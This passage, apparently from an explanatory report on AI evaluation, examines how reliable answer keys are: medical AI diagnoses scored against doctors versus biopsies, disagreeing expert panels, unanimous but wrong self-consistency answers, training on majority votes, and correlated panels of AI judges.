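Huang and colleagues built their own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, which scored 83.4% on the finished key, while the best rival, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1%. Revisions to the key may have helped DeepFact-Eval, which was the challenger in the second and third rounds, whereas GPT-Researcher never challenged the key. But SmolAgents, the challenger in the first round, scored only 68.8%, so taking part did not guarantee a high score. Huang and colleagues also report that no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims,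 where revisions could not have helped it. Its lead is probably real, though the size is less certain.

A similar imbalance affects the team's check of older answer keys. The agent, DeepFact-Eval, initially matched 84.6% of the labels in part of SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind that label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its data suggested a higher risk for a rare one, and other research has linked the gene to the disease. After reviewing such disagreements, the researchers raised the agent's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the estimate could not go down, and any label that SciFact and the agent both got wrong still counted as a success.

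Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the key to the challenger's habits. They plan to keep testing it on the hidden claims, publish each version separately, and bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The experts' return matters more because AI agents will do most of the auditing in between. The hidden claims help because they include entries that no model has challenged. An auditor could protect the rest of the key in the same way by also checking a random sample of the entries on which the key and the challenger agree.

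## Diagnoses scored against doctors and against biopsies

The hidden claims in the DeepFact study made a good test because no expert's opinion could change their answers. Doctors often have a similar check in the biopsy. A pathologist examines the patient's tissue under a microscope, and the result can contradict the opinion of every doctor who saw the patient beforehand. Two studies from 2026 scored an AI system against both doctors' opinions and pathology results.

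### Throat lesions

*Real-Time AI-Based Assessment of Glottic Lesions During Flexible Laryngoscopy* (Kränzlein, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested Zeno AI on 109 patients at a German university hospital. Zeno AI is a commercial system that analyses live video of the vocal folds from a thin, flexible camera. Three experienced examiners, who did not see the AI's output, independently classified each video as unremarkable, benign lesion, or suspected cancer. Their majority verdict was the first reference standard.

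Zeno AI classified 103 patients definitively and marked the other six as uncertain. It matched the examiners' majority on 99 of the 103, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.927. Most of those matches were easy, since all three examiners had called the vocal folds unremarkable in 63 of them. Among the 40 definitively classified patients in whom the majority saw a lesion, the AI matched the majority on 36.

Tissue results were available for 36 patients, and nine of them had cancer or a high-grade precancer, which the study counted together. The examiners did slightly better than the AI on every measure:

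| Measure | What it counts | Zeno AI | Examiners' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Cancers that were flagged | 8 of 9 (88.9%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Specificity | Patients without cancer who were cleared | 25 of 27 (92.6%) | 26 of 27 (96.3%) |
| Positive predictive value | Cancer calls that were right | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Negative predictive value | All-clears that were right | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 26 of 26 (100%) |
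| Kappa | Match with tissue beyond chance | 0.786 | 0.929 |

The AI's one missed case was a high-grade precancer that it had called uncertain, which the study counted as not flagged. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity runs from 57% to 98%, so these results don't show that the examiners are better.

### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

The difference between the AI's kappa against the examiners (0.927) and its kappa against tissue (0.786) doesn't measure the examiners' error. The tissue comparison covers 36 patients, while the examiner comparison covers 103, including all the easy ones with normal-looking vocal folds. The examiner comparison also used three categories instead of two and left out the uncertain verdicts.

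The published counts allow a fairer comparison, using the same 36 patients and the same two categories. Zeno AI matches the examiners on 34 patients (kappa 0.86) and the tissue diagnosis on 33 (kappa 0.79). The difference is one patient with low-grade dysplasia, a mild abnormality that the study did not count as cancer. The AI and most of the examiners suspected cancer in this patient, so the AI's answer counts as correct when scored against the examiners, even though the tissue showed that both were wrong.

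The second study, *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-4o images and written descriptions of 90 growths on the surface of the eye. Pathologists had identified 40 as cancers or precancers and 50 as benign. GPT-4o classified 78.9% correctly, with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 76.0%. The study used a different scale for agreement with the consensus of three eye specialists, where GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.58.

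GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.789 against tissue can't be compared directly with its kappa of 0.58 against the specialists, because accuracy includes chance matches and kappa corrects for them. GPT-4o called half the growths tumours, so it would have been right about half the time by chance. Its kappa against tissue is therefore (0.789 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.58.

GPT-4o's equal kappas against the specialists and the biopsies don't show that the specialists were as accurate as a biopsy, because the growths on which it agreed with them may not be the ones it diagnosed correctly. De Luca and colleagues don't report how well the specialists' diagnoses matched the biopsies. The three specialists also wrote the descriptions that GPT-4o received, which may have steered it towards their opinions.

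Positive predictive value also needs care, because it depends on how common the disease is. In the eye study, 73% of GPT-4o's tumour calls were right, but the researchers had deliberately included many tumours. If only 5% of growths were tumours, about 15% of its tumour calls would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Patients who never have a biopsy

Surgeons do not cut into vocal folds that look healthy. In the throat study, none of the 64 patients whose vocal folds the examiners called unremarkable had surgery, whereas 26 of the 34 with benign-looking lesions did. Ground truth was therefore missing mainly for patients who the doctors agreed had nothing wrong, a gap researchers call partial verification.

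The following counts are invented to show its effect. Doctors examine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. They suspect cancer in 200, operate on all of them, and find 80 of the cancers. The other 800 go home, including 20 with cancer. An AI system also examines all 1,000 patients.

| Invented patients | AI flags cancer | AI clears the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, cancer | 76 | 4 |
| Surgery, no cancer | 30 | 90 |
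| No surgery, cancer | 2 | 18 |
| No surgery, no cancer | 10 | 770 |

A study with tissue results has data for only the first two rows. It would report a sensitivity of 95% for the AI (76 of 80), although the AI found 78% of all the cancers (78 of 100). It would report a specificity of 75% instead of the true 96%, because the patients who were easy to clear never had surgery. It would also report 100% sensitivity for the doctors, however many cancers they had missed, because only patients they suspected of having cancer had a biopsy.

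Using the doctors' opinion for the missing patients would not solve the problem. The AI would gain credit for the 18 cancers that both it and the doctors missed, and lose credit for the two that it caught and the doctors missed.

The examiners' 100% sensitivity in the real study is better supported than this, because surgeons also removed 26 lesions that the examiners had called benign, and none was cancerous. But if three of the 64 unremarkable patients had an early cancer that everyone missed, the examiners' sensitivity would fall to 75% and the AI's to 67%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the study could not have detected it. Kränzlein and colleagues call for future studies to follow up patients who do not have surgery. The eye study avoided this problem by including only growths with a tissue result, so its figures apply only to growths that someone decided to remove.

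### The pathologists behind a tissue result

Pathologists have to interpret a tissue sample, and they can disagree about what they see. The Melanoma Pathology Study (M-Path) therefore used a panel to diagnose 240 skin biopsies. Three internationally recognised specialists first read the biopsies separately, then spent six full days together at a shared microscope and agreed on a diagnosis for each one, according to *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns* (Ghezloo, Chang and colleagues, 2024). They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their opinions over several rounds after learning what the others think.

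The study defines other pathologists' "diagnostic accuracy" as agreement with this panel. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* gives a suggested treatment for each category, starting with none for an ordinary mole, so the diagnosis matters to the patient. Ghezloo and colleagues also used the panel's diagnoses to select training data for a model that finds the parts of a slide pathologists look at longest. They left out any pathologist's reading that was more than one category away from the panel's diagnosis, so a pathologist who saw something the panel had missed may have had no influence on the model.

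Pathologists' standards also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-evaluated growths 20 years after their diagnosis, without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the growths first diagnosed as abnormal moles. Those melanoma diagnoses would have been scored as wrong against an answer key based on the original ones.

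Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement on a larger scale in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*. Eight expert pathologists separately reviewed slides of 792 suspected melanomas from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. They were unanimous on 30 of the 37 thickest melanomas, but on only 10 of the 73 growths that the study labelled non-invasive melanoma, the earliest stage.

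In 72 cases, fewer than five pathologists agreed on a diagnosis, so the panel's most experienced member decided. That person diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any other member, and non-invasive melanoma less often. They called 37 of the 72 cases invasive melanoma and six non-invasive. A different tie-breaker could have produced a different answer key from the same slides and votes.

The panel's diagnosis differed from the original hospital's in 14.9% of cases, including 11 in which all eight panel members agreed with one another. The hospital may have been right in some of these cases, because the panel saw only slides with the standard stain, while hospitals could use additional stains that help identify melanoma. At the hospital that routinely used such stains on doubtful growths and required two people to confirm every melanoma, only 5.7% of diagnoses differed from the panel's.

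### Panel opinion, tissue and later outcome

Medical reference standards can be ranked by how much they depend on the kind of judgment under test.

| Reference standard | Who or what decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Panel opinion | Other doctors viewing the same images | They may share the tested doctor's mistakes |
| Tissue | Pathologists viewing cells | Doctors choose who has a biopsy, and pathologists may disagree |
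| Later outcome | Whether the disease appears or spreads | It takes time, and treatment can change it |

Some answer keys combine these sources. To build the answer key for a test of AI models on 401 images from inside the bladder, two urologists first answered the questions without seeing the diagnoses that came with the images, then looked at those diagnoses and settled their differences. In *Authors' Reply* (2026), Tsai and Huang describe the result as expert consensus informed by the sources, and accept that tissue remains the definitive standard for classifying these lesions. The key draws on more information than a consensus based on the images alone, but its independence depends on where each original diagnosis came from, and the sources ranged from medical atlases to educational videos.

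Later outcome is the most independent of the three, but it often measures something slightly different from whether the diagnosis was correct. If a surgeon removes an early melanoma and the patient stays well, either the operation worked or the growth was never dangerous. Outcomes are most informative for untreated patients, who are also the ones without tissue results.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

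Psychiatry has no biopsy to check a diagnosis against, but predictions can be checked against outcomes such as suicide. An analysis of many studies found that clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, which gives little reason to rely on expert opinion alone. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a Stanford study presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

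Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters or noise. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor, and those for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The lowest was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means the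 raters agreed less than chance would predict.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that raters disagreed most where the risk was highest. On average, individual scores were 0.60 points from the three raters' mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The average distance was marginally larger for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, though also 0.60 when rounded. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Low-severity cases produced slightly more disagreement than moderate ones, so disagreement did not rise steadily with risk.

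As with the disputed Thai bar essays, averaging the scores for boundaries can produce a judgment that no rater made. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, which under the scoring guide means the reply clearly states the AI's role and recommends seeking care when needed. Psychiatrist C gave 163 of those replies a 2, which means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. The average of the two scores is 3, which means a partial disclaimer.

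In interviews, A said it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of the size of each camp, but the midpoint would still be no one's view. Jafari said of averaging, "You end up steering your model toward no one's ideal at all." Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that more than 100 psychiatrists the researchers polled at a conference were also almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness.

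The paper argues that discussion could not settle such differences because they reflect incompatible clinical philosophies. That seems too strong for boundaries. The scoring guide combined a fact anyone can check, whether a reply says it comes from an AI, with a policy question, whether it should say so. It also didn't make clear how to score a reply that recommended professional care without a disclaimer. Separate questions would probably have produced high agreement on the fact and left a clear disagreement about the policy.

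The harm scores also fit the paper's explanation poorly. The paper takes C's high scores to mean that C found the replies more dangerous than the others did, but in its scoring guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Either C found the replies safer than the others did, or C read the scale backwards, which would be a rating error rather than a difference in clinical philosophy.

Other clinicians have agreed with each other more closely when using a different scoring guide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed mental health clinicians used a guide called VERA-MH to rate simulated conversations about suicide risk, and their ratings were generally consistent. They still differed 34% of the time on whether the chatbot guided users to human care, a question similar to the one A and C disagreed about.

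Greater consistency would still not show which replies help people. One of the Stanford psychiatrists told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response." A trial could randomly assign users to different chatbots and compare how they were doing months later, but it would test each chatbot as a whole and could not show whether a particular reply deserved a 2 or a 4.

### What a split panel does to an expert's score

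If the experts who wrote the answer key disagreed with one another, another expert will struggle to score well against it. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, express this as a simple formula. If a share p of the panel chose the majority answer, a further expert who judges as the panel does should choose it with probability p:

expected accuracy = p

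"Accuracy" here means matching the majority. If five doctors split three to two on every case, p is 0.6, and a sixth doctor should match the majority about 60% of the time. The chance of that doctor matching it on at least 80 of 100 cases is about 1 in 60,000. Flipping a coin would match it on about 50, so a test made up of such cases can hardly distinguish an expert from someone guessing.

Elangovan and colleagues checked the formula on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had provided the reference answers, and three others were scored against them. Across findings, the three averaged about 95% where the panel was unanimous and 63% where it had split three to two. The table shows the results for one finding, the presence of a support device such as a tube or pacemaker.

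| Panel vote | X-rays | Expected accuracy | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 97% | 98% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| 3–2 | 50 | 60% | 67% | 62% |

The formula gives 100% for a unanimous vote, but the researchers used 97% to allow for the chance that a sixth radiologist would disagree. Gemini 3 was 26 points behind the radiologists on the unanimous X-rays and only five points behind on the most disputed ones. If the test had contained only disputed X-rays, the model would have looked almost as good as the radiologists.

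Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. In the first version of their paper, titled *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs*, they say this becomes critical when overall performance is below 80%. They also treat a tie-breaker's decision as one more opinion, since another tie-breaker might have decided differently. On that view, the 72 melanoma cases settled by one pathologist remain uncertain.

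The formula predicts how a typical expert will score, but it is not a strict limit. The radiologists scored ten points above its prediction on the 4–1 X-rays. A program can also exceed it by learning to give the answer most experts would give. If 60% of all radiologists would call an X-ray positive, a randomly chosen panel of five will have a positive majority 68% of the time. A program that always answers "positive" will match the panel that often, while a randomly chosen radiologist will match it only 54% of the time. The model trained on Reddit emotion labels may have outscored most of its annotators this way.

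The formula also does not limit how often an expert can be right, because the answer key for the X-rays was only the radiologists' majority opinion. Where the panel split three to two, a later scan might show that the minority was right, and a system that had agreed with the minority would have lost a mark for a correct diagnosis.

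## Medical questions on which every sampled answer is the same and wrong

A language model generates text partly at random, so its answer to the same question may differ each time. Self-consistency means drawing several answers to one question and taking the most common. Developers often also use the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives the rationale that an uncertain model will produce scattered answers, so agreement suggests that the answer is right.

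Samples from one model can all repeat a mistake it has learned. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a question about a patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke and now has a fever, a cough and a new patch of infected lung. A small model answered it eight times and each time named *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause, a bacterium that often causes pneumonia in people who fall ill at home. The correct answer in the key is *Staphylococcus aureus*, a more likely cause in someone infected in hospital.

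### One hundred wrong answers among 746

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), in a published question-answering system that draws eight answers, each with a written explanation. If the answers differ, the system searches a medical library and tries again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. The table shows the same result for three other tests.

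| Test | Questions with immediate agreement | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the test's answer key. Exam keys contain errors too, but those are unlikely to explain much of a 79% error rate. Agreement still provides some information. On MedQA, the error rate was 13.4% when the samples agreed immediately and 58.2% when they took until the fourth round to agree. But how likely eight matching answers are to be right depends heavily on how hard the question is, and on MedXpertQA a user who saw them should have expected the answer to be wrong.

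The 100 wrong answers and the 646 right ones each received all eight votes, so a rule based only on the votes has to accept all 746 or reject them all.

Drawing more samples would not correct a consistently wrong answer. If a model picks a particular wrong option 95% of the time, the chance that eight samples all give that answer is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With 64 samples, that chance drops to about 4%, but the wrong option will still win by about 61 votes to 3. A right option that the model picks 95% of the time will win by the same margin.

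Rewording the question may not change a wrong answer either. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 answered 200 MedQA questions with five styles of prompt. It chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 of them.

### Comparing the eight explanations

Because the sampled answers are identical, Wang and colleagues look at the explanations. They expected the explanations to give the same medical reason each time when the answer is correct, and a different reason each time when it is wrong.

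To test this, a program extracts the concluding claim from each explanation. A language model then estimates how likely it is that one claim follows from another, in both directions, for each of the 28 possible pairs. The score is

support = average over all pairs of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ)

where eᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that claim j follows from claim i. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities means that a pair scores highly only if each claim supports the other.

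This check was weak, and the pneumonia case suggests one reason. All eight explanations relied on the assumption that the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, so answers that share a mistake can also share a justification for it. The extraction may also discard much of the reasoning. In the paper's worked example, the extracted claim only restates the chosen option in full and says that it is the most accurate.

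### Searching for evidence against the answer

The other check tests whether opposing evidence changes the model's answer. The model writes two to four search queries meant to find evidence against its unanimous answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers another eight times with access to the documents. Its instructions are to take the challenge seriously, with the caveat "do not change your answer unless the evidence genuinely warrants it".

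In the pneumonia case, the model searched for common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. All eight new answers were *Staphylococcus aureus*. On another question, about an antibody that stops bacteria from sticking to mucous membranes, the original answer was right and all eight new answers matched it.

Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro medicine and MedMCQA, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% where it was correct. The documents seem to have caused most of these changes. With the challenging instructions but no documents, none of the 746 majority answers on MedQA changed. Documents retrieved for other questions changed 1.0% of the wrong answers, while relevant documents with neutral instructions changed 12.0%.

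On MedQA, however, the counter-evidence overturned only 14 of the 100 wrong answers, along with about 27 of the 646 correct ones (4.2%). When the model changed its answer, the original had been correct about two times in three. Discarding every overturned answer would still leave 86 wrong answers among 705, lowering the error rate from 13.4% to 12.2%.

### Reading the AUROC figures

A finer score can count how many of the eight new answers match the original, rather than only recording whether the majority changed. Researchers often judge such scores by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 if all answers score the same.

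Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.696 on MedQA for a score that combines 34 features of how agreement formed, against 0.512 for agreement in the final round. Both figures cover all the MedQA questions, not just the unanimous ones. Final-round agreement performs poorly because the system keeps going until the samples agree, so nearly every final vote is unanimous. First-round agreement, which ordinary self-consistency also provides, reached 0.677. The combined score therefore improves on ordinary self-consistency by about 0.02, compared with 0.18 over final-round agreement.

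The checks make more difference on the 746 unanimous questions, where votes are useless:

| Score | AUROC on unanimous MedQA answers |
|---|---|
| Any count of votes | 0.5 |
| Support among the explanations | 0.587 |
| Share of new answers that kept the original | 0.642 |
| Both checks together | 0.685 |
| Probability the model gave to its own text | 0.680 |
| Both checks and that probability | 0.730 |

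The probability that a model assigned to its own words takes almost no computation, and on these questions it did about as well as the two checks. The counter-evidence search took a median of 114 seconds per question, longer than the 72 seconds the system took to answer. But the probability is not a dependable measure. On MedQA as a whole its AUROC was 0.400, meaning it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

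### Declining to answer

The system then uses the two checks to decide when to withhold a unanimous answer and refer the question to a clinician. The researchers split the questions in half at random. They used one half, with its answer key, to choose the cut-off score that let the system answer the most questions while keeping the error rate at or below 15%, with 95% confidence. They tested the cut-off on the other half and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

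On average, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The table applies these rates to all 746 questions and compares the rule with simpler policies.

| Policy for the 746 unanimous answers | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give them all | 746 | 100 | 13.4% |
| Withhold those that counter-evidence overturned | 705 | 86 | 12.2% |
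| Withhold 333 at random | 413 | 55 | 13.4% |
| Withhold those below the cut-off | 413 | 37 | 9.0% |

About 37 of the 100 wrong answers would therefore still reach the user. The system would withhold the other 63, along with about 270 correct ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would let through about 55 wrong ones, so the checks stop about 18 more wrong answers than chance would.

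The 15% guarantee is also modest, because the error rate was 13.4% without any checks, though there were too few questions to prove with 95% confidence that it was below 15%. When the researchers asked for an error rate of at most 10%, no cut-off qualified until they added more questions with known answers. The system then answered about 22% of the unanimous questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee applies to the questions as a group, and the error rate is higher in some specialties. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the answers above the 15% rule's cut-off were wrong, although that figure is based on only 42 unanimous questions.

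### How discussion produces agreement

When the sampled answers disagree, the system includes them in the next round's prompt and asks for responses "towards lower entropy", which in effect means with less variety. Agreement in later rounds may therefore be partly due to this instruction. The questions that reach later rounds are probably also harder, so the 58.2% error rate in the fourth round doesn't show how much the instruction increased errors.

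Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six systems that imitate a hospital team meeting. Copies of a language model play specialists, comment on one another's answers and settle on a joint one. The teams were more accurate than a single model in some settings, but less accurate in many where the single model was already strong.

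An AI auditor followed 14,400 cases and looked for ten kinds of failure. The ones below trace a route from a mistake to a false consensus:

| Failure | Cases affected |
|---|---|
| An agent reports a fact or image finding that the source does not support | 16.63% |
| Agents repeat their first views instead of going back to the evidence | 98.42% |
| The final answer follows an agent's role rather than the evidence | 28.76% |
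| The final answer ignores contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |

In one case, an agent initially chose the correct option but mistook the label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and the discussion that followed built on that mistake. Agents can also choose the same option for incompatible reasons. If a summary reports only the shared choice, the doctor who reads it won't see the conflict.

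The 98.42% figure overstates the problem, because a case counted if its discussion contained even one repetition. Medical experts also checked 200 of the auditor's positive findings, and a majority of them rejected 48 as false alarms. The 5.11% figure is smaller but more worrying, because in those cases at least one agent had the right answer and the group discarded it.

Agents deferred to certain roles in 35.30% of first attempts at a joint answer and 68.75% of third attempts. The cases that needed a third attempt may have been unusual, so longer discussion may not explain all of the increase. Still, extra rounds evidently did not get the agents to rely on the evidence instead.

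### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to notice. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question from models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors that were the same every time stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

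Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over five tests and two model sizes. But two wrong samples were more likely to give the same answer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, that probability rose from 65% to 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

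High agreement can also mislead users of commercial models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall. Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller check of Anthropic's Claude models, up to Opus 4.7.

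Unanimous answers are wrong much less often on a test that the model has nearly mastered. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test five times each. All five answers agreed on 92.8% of the questions, and the majority answer was right on 99.0%. Only about ten majority answers were wrong, so at most about 1% of the unanimous answers were wrong. But on the questions it missed, GPT-5 typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

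*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) provides the closest evidence for medicine on the models of late 2026. It tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a funded vaccine. Each model answered each question once without help, so the results can't show how often repeated samples agree on a mistake. They do show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The rate was 6.6% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, 12.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 47.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. One general practitioner wrote the answer key, and nobody has independently reviewed it yet.

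Epstein also gave the models the text of the relevant rule, which corrected 86% of the failures. Retrieved counter-evidence corrected only 14% of the unanimous MedQA errors. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and questions differ and Epstein supplied the exact passage behind each answer. But they suggest that finding the right document may be a bigger obstacle than getting a model to correct its answer.

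### Training on the majority answer

Some researchers go further and train a model on its own majority answers as if they were correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call the method test-time reinforcement learning. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, without access to the correct answer.
2. A program finds the most common answer.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it and 0 to the rest.
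4. Training adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%, even though the majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the questions. 92% of the rewards were still correct because the model's wrong answers were so scattered. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

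A short formula shows when this works. If the majority answer is wrong, the program wrongly rewards the samples that gave it and wrongly withholds a reward from any correct samples. The share of rewards that are right is therefore

1 − q − c

where q is the share of samples that gave the majority answer and c is the share that gave the correct one. If 17% of samples give the wrong majority answer and 3% give the correct one, 80% of the rewards are right. But if seven of eight samples choose the same wrong option on a medical question and the eighth is correct, every reward is wrong. Multiple-choice tests make such concentration more likely because there are few options. On GPQA Diamond, the same training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 29.1% to 27.7%.

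More samples don't fix a wrong majority either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the medical one, divides the vote's errors into two parts: chance error in the sample, which shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows, and the model's preference for a wrong answer, which stays the same. With two possible answers and 25 samples, a model that picks the right answer 60% of the time will reach the right majority about 85% of the time. If it picks the right answer only 40% of the time, that falls to about 15%, and more samples will lower it further. The study concludes that nobody can generally tell these two situations apart without outside information about the correct answers.

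It also tested Zuo and colleagues' method on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about what guessing among ten options would achieve.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both outcomes as the strengthening of whatever a model already prefers. If p is the probability of the majority answer and a round of training multiplies its odds by k, the new probability is

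kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 2, the odds of an answer double at each step, so one that starts at 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether or not it is correct. He et al. also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward based on the model's own confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

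When He and colleagues trained a model on majority answers to about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first improved as much as it did with correct answers. Later, the model's sampled answers agreed more and more while accuracy fell. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided this collapse, even in a test using 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were wrong. In that test, the model improved on two separate mathematics competitions, perhaps because it had learned something general about solving problems. Its majority answers to the 32 problems were still wrong when training ended.

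## Panels of AI judges that share their mistakes

Samples from one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so researchers who use AI to grade answers often poll several models instead. The mathematical case for polling goes back to a theorem about juries, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, which covers majority votes between two alternatives. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

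Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A majority vote of nine such judges is right about 90% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three judges and about 27% with nine.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists among these influences shared evidence, concepts and methods, and circumstances such as noise or heat. AI judges read the same text and have overlapping training data.

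In a hypothetical panel, each judge is right on 90% of ordinary questions but only 10% of misleading ones, and a quarter of the questions are misleading. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%, and the judges' errors are independent within each kind of question.

| Judges | Right 70% of the time on every question | A quarter of the questions are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
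| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 75.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75.0% |

A large panel gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy never rises above 75%.

### Nine judges and 2.18 votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real AI judges fall short of independence. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the study treated their most common label as correct. Each model matched that label on 64% to 72% of the pairs.

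For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, converts this into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

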